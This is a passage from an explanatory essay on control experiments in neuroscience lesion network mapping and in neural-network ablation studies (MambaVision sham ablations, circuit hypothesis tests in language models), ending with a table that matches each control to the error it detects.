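| Used 100 lesions from patients with mixed symptoms | Remission from addiction | 0.93 |
| Used 100 artificial lesions | Remission from addiction | 0.71 |
| Rewired the healthy connections, keeping each region's number of connections | Neglect | 0.66 |

The last test preserves degree, so it supports the claim that degree shapes the maps. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also compared 78 maps for which they had lesion data with maps from random artificial lesions. Seventy of the 78 did not differ significantly, even by a lenient standard.

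Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. Nine basic properties of the healthy connections explained 93% of the variation in the maps on average, but the regression gave each map its own weights, so the same properties could explain all the variation in two completely different maps. The published maps were also far from identical. Across 102 of them, the average correlation between maps was 0.40, ignoring sign, and two maps with that correlation share about 16% of their variation.

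### The replies

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, replied that they already correct for the overlap. They rely on specificity tests, which compare a condition's lesions with lesions from other conditions (Askham, 2026, *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, for instance, used 716 lesions from 22 syndromes for comparison.

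Van den Heuvel and colleagues object that a large mixed set of lesions produces the degree pattern, so this test only shows whether a map differs from degree. That seems worth testing, given their own criticism. Their simulations are a better objection. They ran the standard tests on random sets of simulated lesions, which had no symptom in common, and found that passing required only a modest overlap between lesions. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), 64% of sets with an average overlap of 0.16 produced significant regions, and almost all sets above 0.25 did.

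Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, proposed a stricter test. They moved the lesions to random places 10,000 times, keeping their sizes, shapes and amount of overlap. A region counted only if more of the real lesions connected to it than expected from the random placements, so hubs needed more connected lesions to count than other regions did.

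Lesions causing visual deficits were still linked to the visual cortex and its relay in the thalamus. Amnesia was linked to the hippocampus and cingulate cortex, and stuttering to the putamen, a deep structure involved in movement. No link to any region remained for migraine, for 100 mixed lesions or for 100 artificial ones.

These results conflict with the January paper less than the two titles suggest. Van den Heuvel and colleagues had found that the migraine map closely followed degree (a correlation of 0.70) while the amnesia map hardly did (0.12). About half of the amnesia lesions were in the thalamus, so they were not randomly scattered. But a map can pass the new test simply because its lesions were close together. Lesions that cluster in the visual pathway, for example, will connect to visual cortex more than lesions placed at random. Passing therefore does not show that the network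 explains the symptom better than the lesion sites do.

Comparing related symptoms is more informative. Cui and colleagues compared patients unaware of their paralysis with those unaware of their blindness. After removing what the two maps shared, they found mostly motor areas for the first group and visual areas for the second. This resembles patching with a closely matched sentence.

Luca Cocchi, who co-wrote the January paper, told The Transmitter that the method is probably beyond saving. Aaron Boes, who helped develop the method, said that the maps often improve his laboratory's predictions of symptoms in new patients. But František Váša, who belongs to neither team, cited a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict deficits after stroke. The fairest test is probably whether the maps predict symptoms in new patients better than the lesion sites alone do. For now, a published map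 that nobody has compared with randomly placed lesions is weak evidence of a network specific to its condition.

### A sham ablation

Overwriting an activation shifts the residual stream, and at some points in a network any shift of that size may do damage. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Tahmina Kousar and Tehseen Zia measured this effect in models that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of an image in sequence.

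If a block's output is $x$ and its average output is $\bar{x}$, mean ablation adds the difference $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the output. Kousar and Zia's sham instead adds $\Pi\Delta$, where $\Pi$ shuffles the channels (the individual numbers in the vector). For example, if $\Delta$ is $(3, 0, -4)$, a shuffled version is $(-4, 3, 0)$. Both vectors have length 5 but point in different directions. The content effect is the damage from the real ablation minus the damage from the shuffled one.

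They tested every block on 50,000 images, with ten shuffles each. In MambaVision-T, the smallest version, the average content effect was −0.016 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Ablating one attention block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other block, but the shuffled disturbance lowered it by 1.29 points. The block seems to sit where the network is especially sensitive, but an ordinary study, without the shuffled comparison, would have ranked it as the most important.

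The test can detect content when it is present. In DeiT-Small, an image model that uses only attention, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones in a single layer. In Swin-T, another attention model, the largest difference was 1.0 point.

But the average makes MambaVision-T look more unusual than it is. In DeiT-Small, shuffling did more damage than ablation in some layers and less in others, and the average content effect was only −0.108. Single blocks are a better guide, and only one of the 12 in MambaVision-T had a significant content effect, of 0.19 points.

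Ablating a block in MambaVision-T also does little damage of any kind, 0.34 points on average compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small, which leaves less room for a difference. Kousar and Zia therefore also measured content effects relative to damage, on a scale where 0 means that shuffling does as much damage as ablation in every block and 1 means that the content effects are as large as the damage itself. MambaVision-T scored 0.20, close to the 0.24 of Swin-T, one of the two attention models. The other, DeiT-Small, scored 0.91.

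### What shuffling leaves uncontrolled

Shuffling matches the size and place of a disturbance but not its direction, and later layers may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Shuffling can also move a large value into a channel whose values are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the sham was not a neutral baseline, because it did 10.1 points of harm compared with 1.4 for the real ablation.

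To check for this in MambaVision-T, Kousar and Zia flipped the signs of random channels instead, which keeps each value's size in its own channel. The average content effect was again close to zero, at −0.005 points. Sign flipping is a weaker sham because about half of the channels still change as they do in the real ablation.

Mean ablation also differs from the sham in that it removes what the block computed about the image. The sham leaves the block's output in place and adds a disturbance to it. Equal damage could therefore come from lost information in one case and misleading input in the other. The result shows that the size of the drop is no evidence of what the block contributes, but not that the block contributes nothing.

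### Removing all the blocks of one type

Kousar and Zia found much clearer evidence of content when they removed several blocks together. Each group in the table consists of the six blocks of one type in MambaVision-T. The figures are points of accuracy lost.

| Group | Sum of six single ablations | All six ablated together | All six shuffled separately | All six shuffled alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
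| Attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 |
| Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |

Removing all six attention blocks did about seven times as much damage as expected from the single ablations. Part of the excess could arise because the disturbances point in similar directions. Two disturbances of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point the same way, but only to about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. Shuffling each block differently destroys any such alignment, which makes the sham too mild. The last column shows a sham that applied the same shuffle to all blocks at the same stage of the network, which preserves the alignment. This sham did more damage, but still far less than the real ablation.

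In all three sizes of MambaVision, the effect of removing a whole group was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the effects of removing its blocks one at a time, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 times for the aligned shams. Blocks of the same type probably compensate for one another, as in the OR circuit, so removing one does little damage. A single block can therefore have a content effect near zero even when the group makes a large shared contribution.

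For pairs of blocks, the geometry explains most of the compounding. Only one of the four attention pairs that compounded most did significantly more damage than its aligned sham. The experiment also can't show that attention matters more than Mamba. At each stage of MambaVision, all the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks, so the difference between the groups could be due to their positions.

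### Circuits against random circuits

Studies of language models usually compare the effect of ablating the chosen units with that of ablating the same number of random units, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did for grammar. Matching the number of units does not match the size of the disturbance. Units chosen for their strong responses probably have larger activations, so setting them to zero changes the network's state more. A shuffled ablation would control for this difference.

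Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for whole circuits. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the examples.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
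- **Minimality:** cutting any connection in the circuit should matter more than cutting a connection in a random path added to it.

They applied these tests to two circuits that engineers had built into small models and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones. The discovered circuits were IOI, induction (continuing a repeated sequence), docstring (predicting the next variable name in a program's documentation), and greater-than (completing a date with a later year).

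| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass in the first two columns means only that the test found no significant departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses such departures. The failures are more informative. About 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed without much effect on how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour.

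Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit passed if it was significantly better than 90% of random circuits, which in practice means beating at least 96 of the 100. The IOI and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections. So these two circuits are far from arbitrary, even though they failed every strict test.

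Ablating the circuits gave less clear results. Ablating each of the four did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, ablating the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage. This may be a harsh comparison in a model with only four layers, where a random circuit can easily include some of the same connections.

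When the replacement activations came from a similar sentence, ablating the whole model even did less damage than ablating only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern in the IOI heads. Shi and colleagues conclude that ablation damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

A single comparison can also mislead. With one shuffle, the first block of Swin-T appeared to have a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was 0.32. Shi and colleagues warn that changes to the experimental set-up can alter their results on circuits, and Miller and colleagues found something similar when they varied the ablation method. Repeating a test with new sentences, new random circuits and another replacement value takes little effort in a network. Without such repetition, a difference from one baseline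 may be due to the choice of baseline.

### Matching the control to the error

| Control | Error it can detect |
|---|---|
| Sham surgery, inert injection, or light without the light-sensitive protein | Attributing effects of the procedure to the loss of brain function |
| Lesion of the same size elsewhere | Attributing a general effect of brain damage to one area |
| Brief silencing before and after a long period of silencing | Concluding from a recovery that the area was not in use |
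| Lesions moved to random places | Mistaking the brain's hubs for a network specific to a symptom |
| Shuffled ablation of equal size | Mistaking a fragile position for an important component |
| The same shuffle for every block in a group | Mistaking disturbances that add up for lost information |
| Gradual changes in a component's dose | Mistaking a graded response for a backup that switches on |
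| Planted hidden pathways | Trusting a detector that misses patches working by the wrong mechanism |
| Random circuits of the same size | Crediting a circuit with what most circuits of that size would do |
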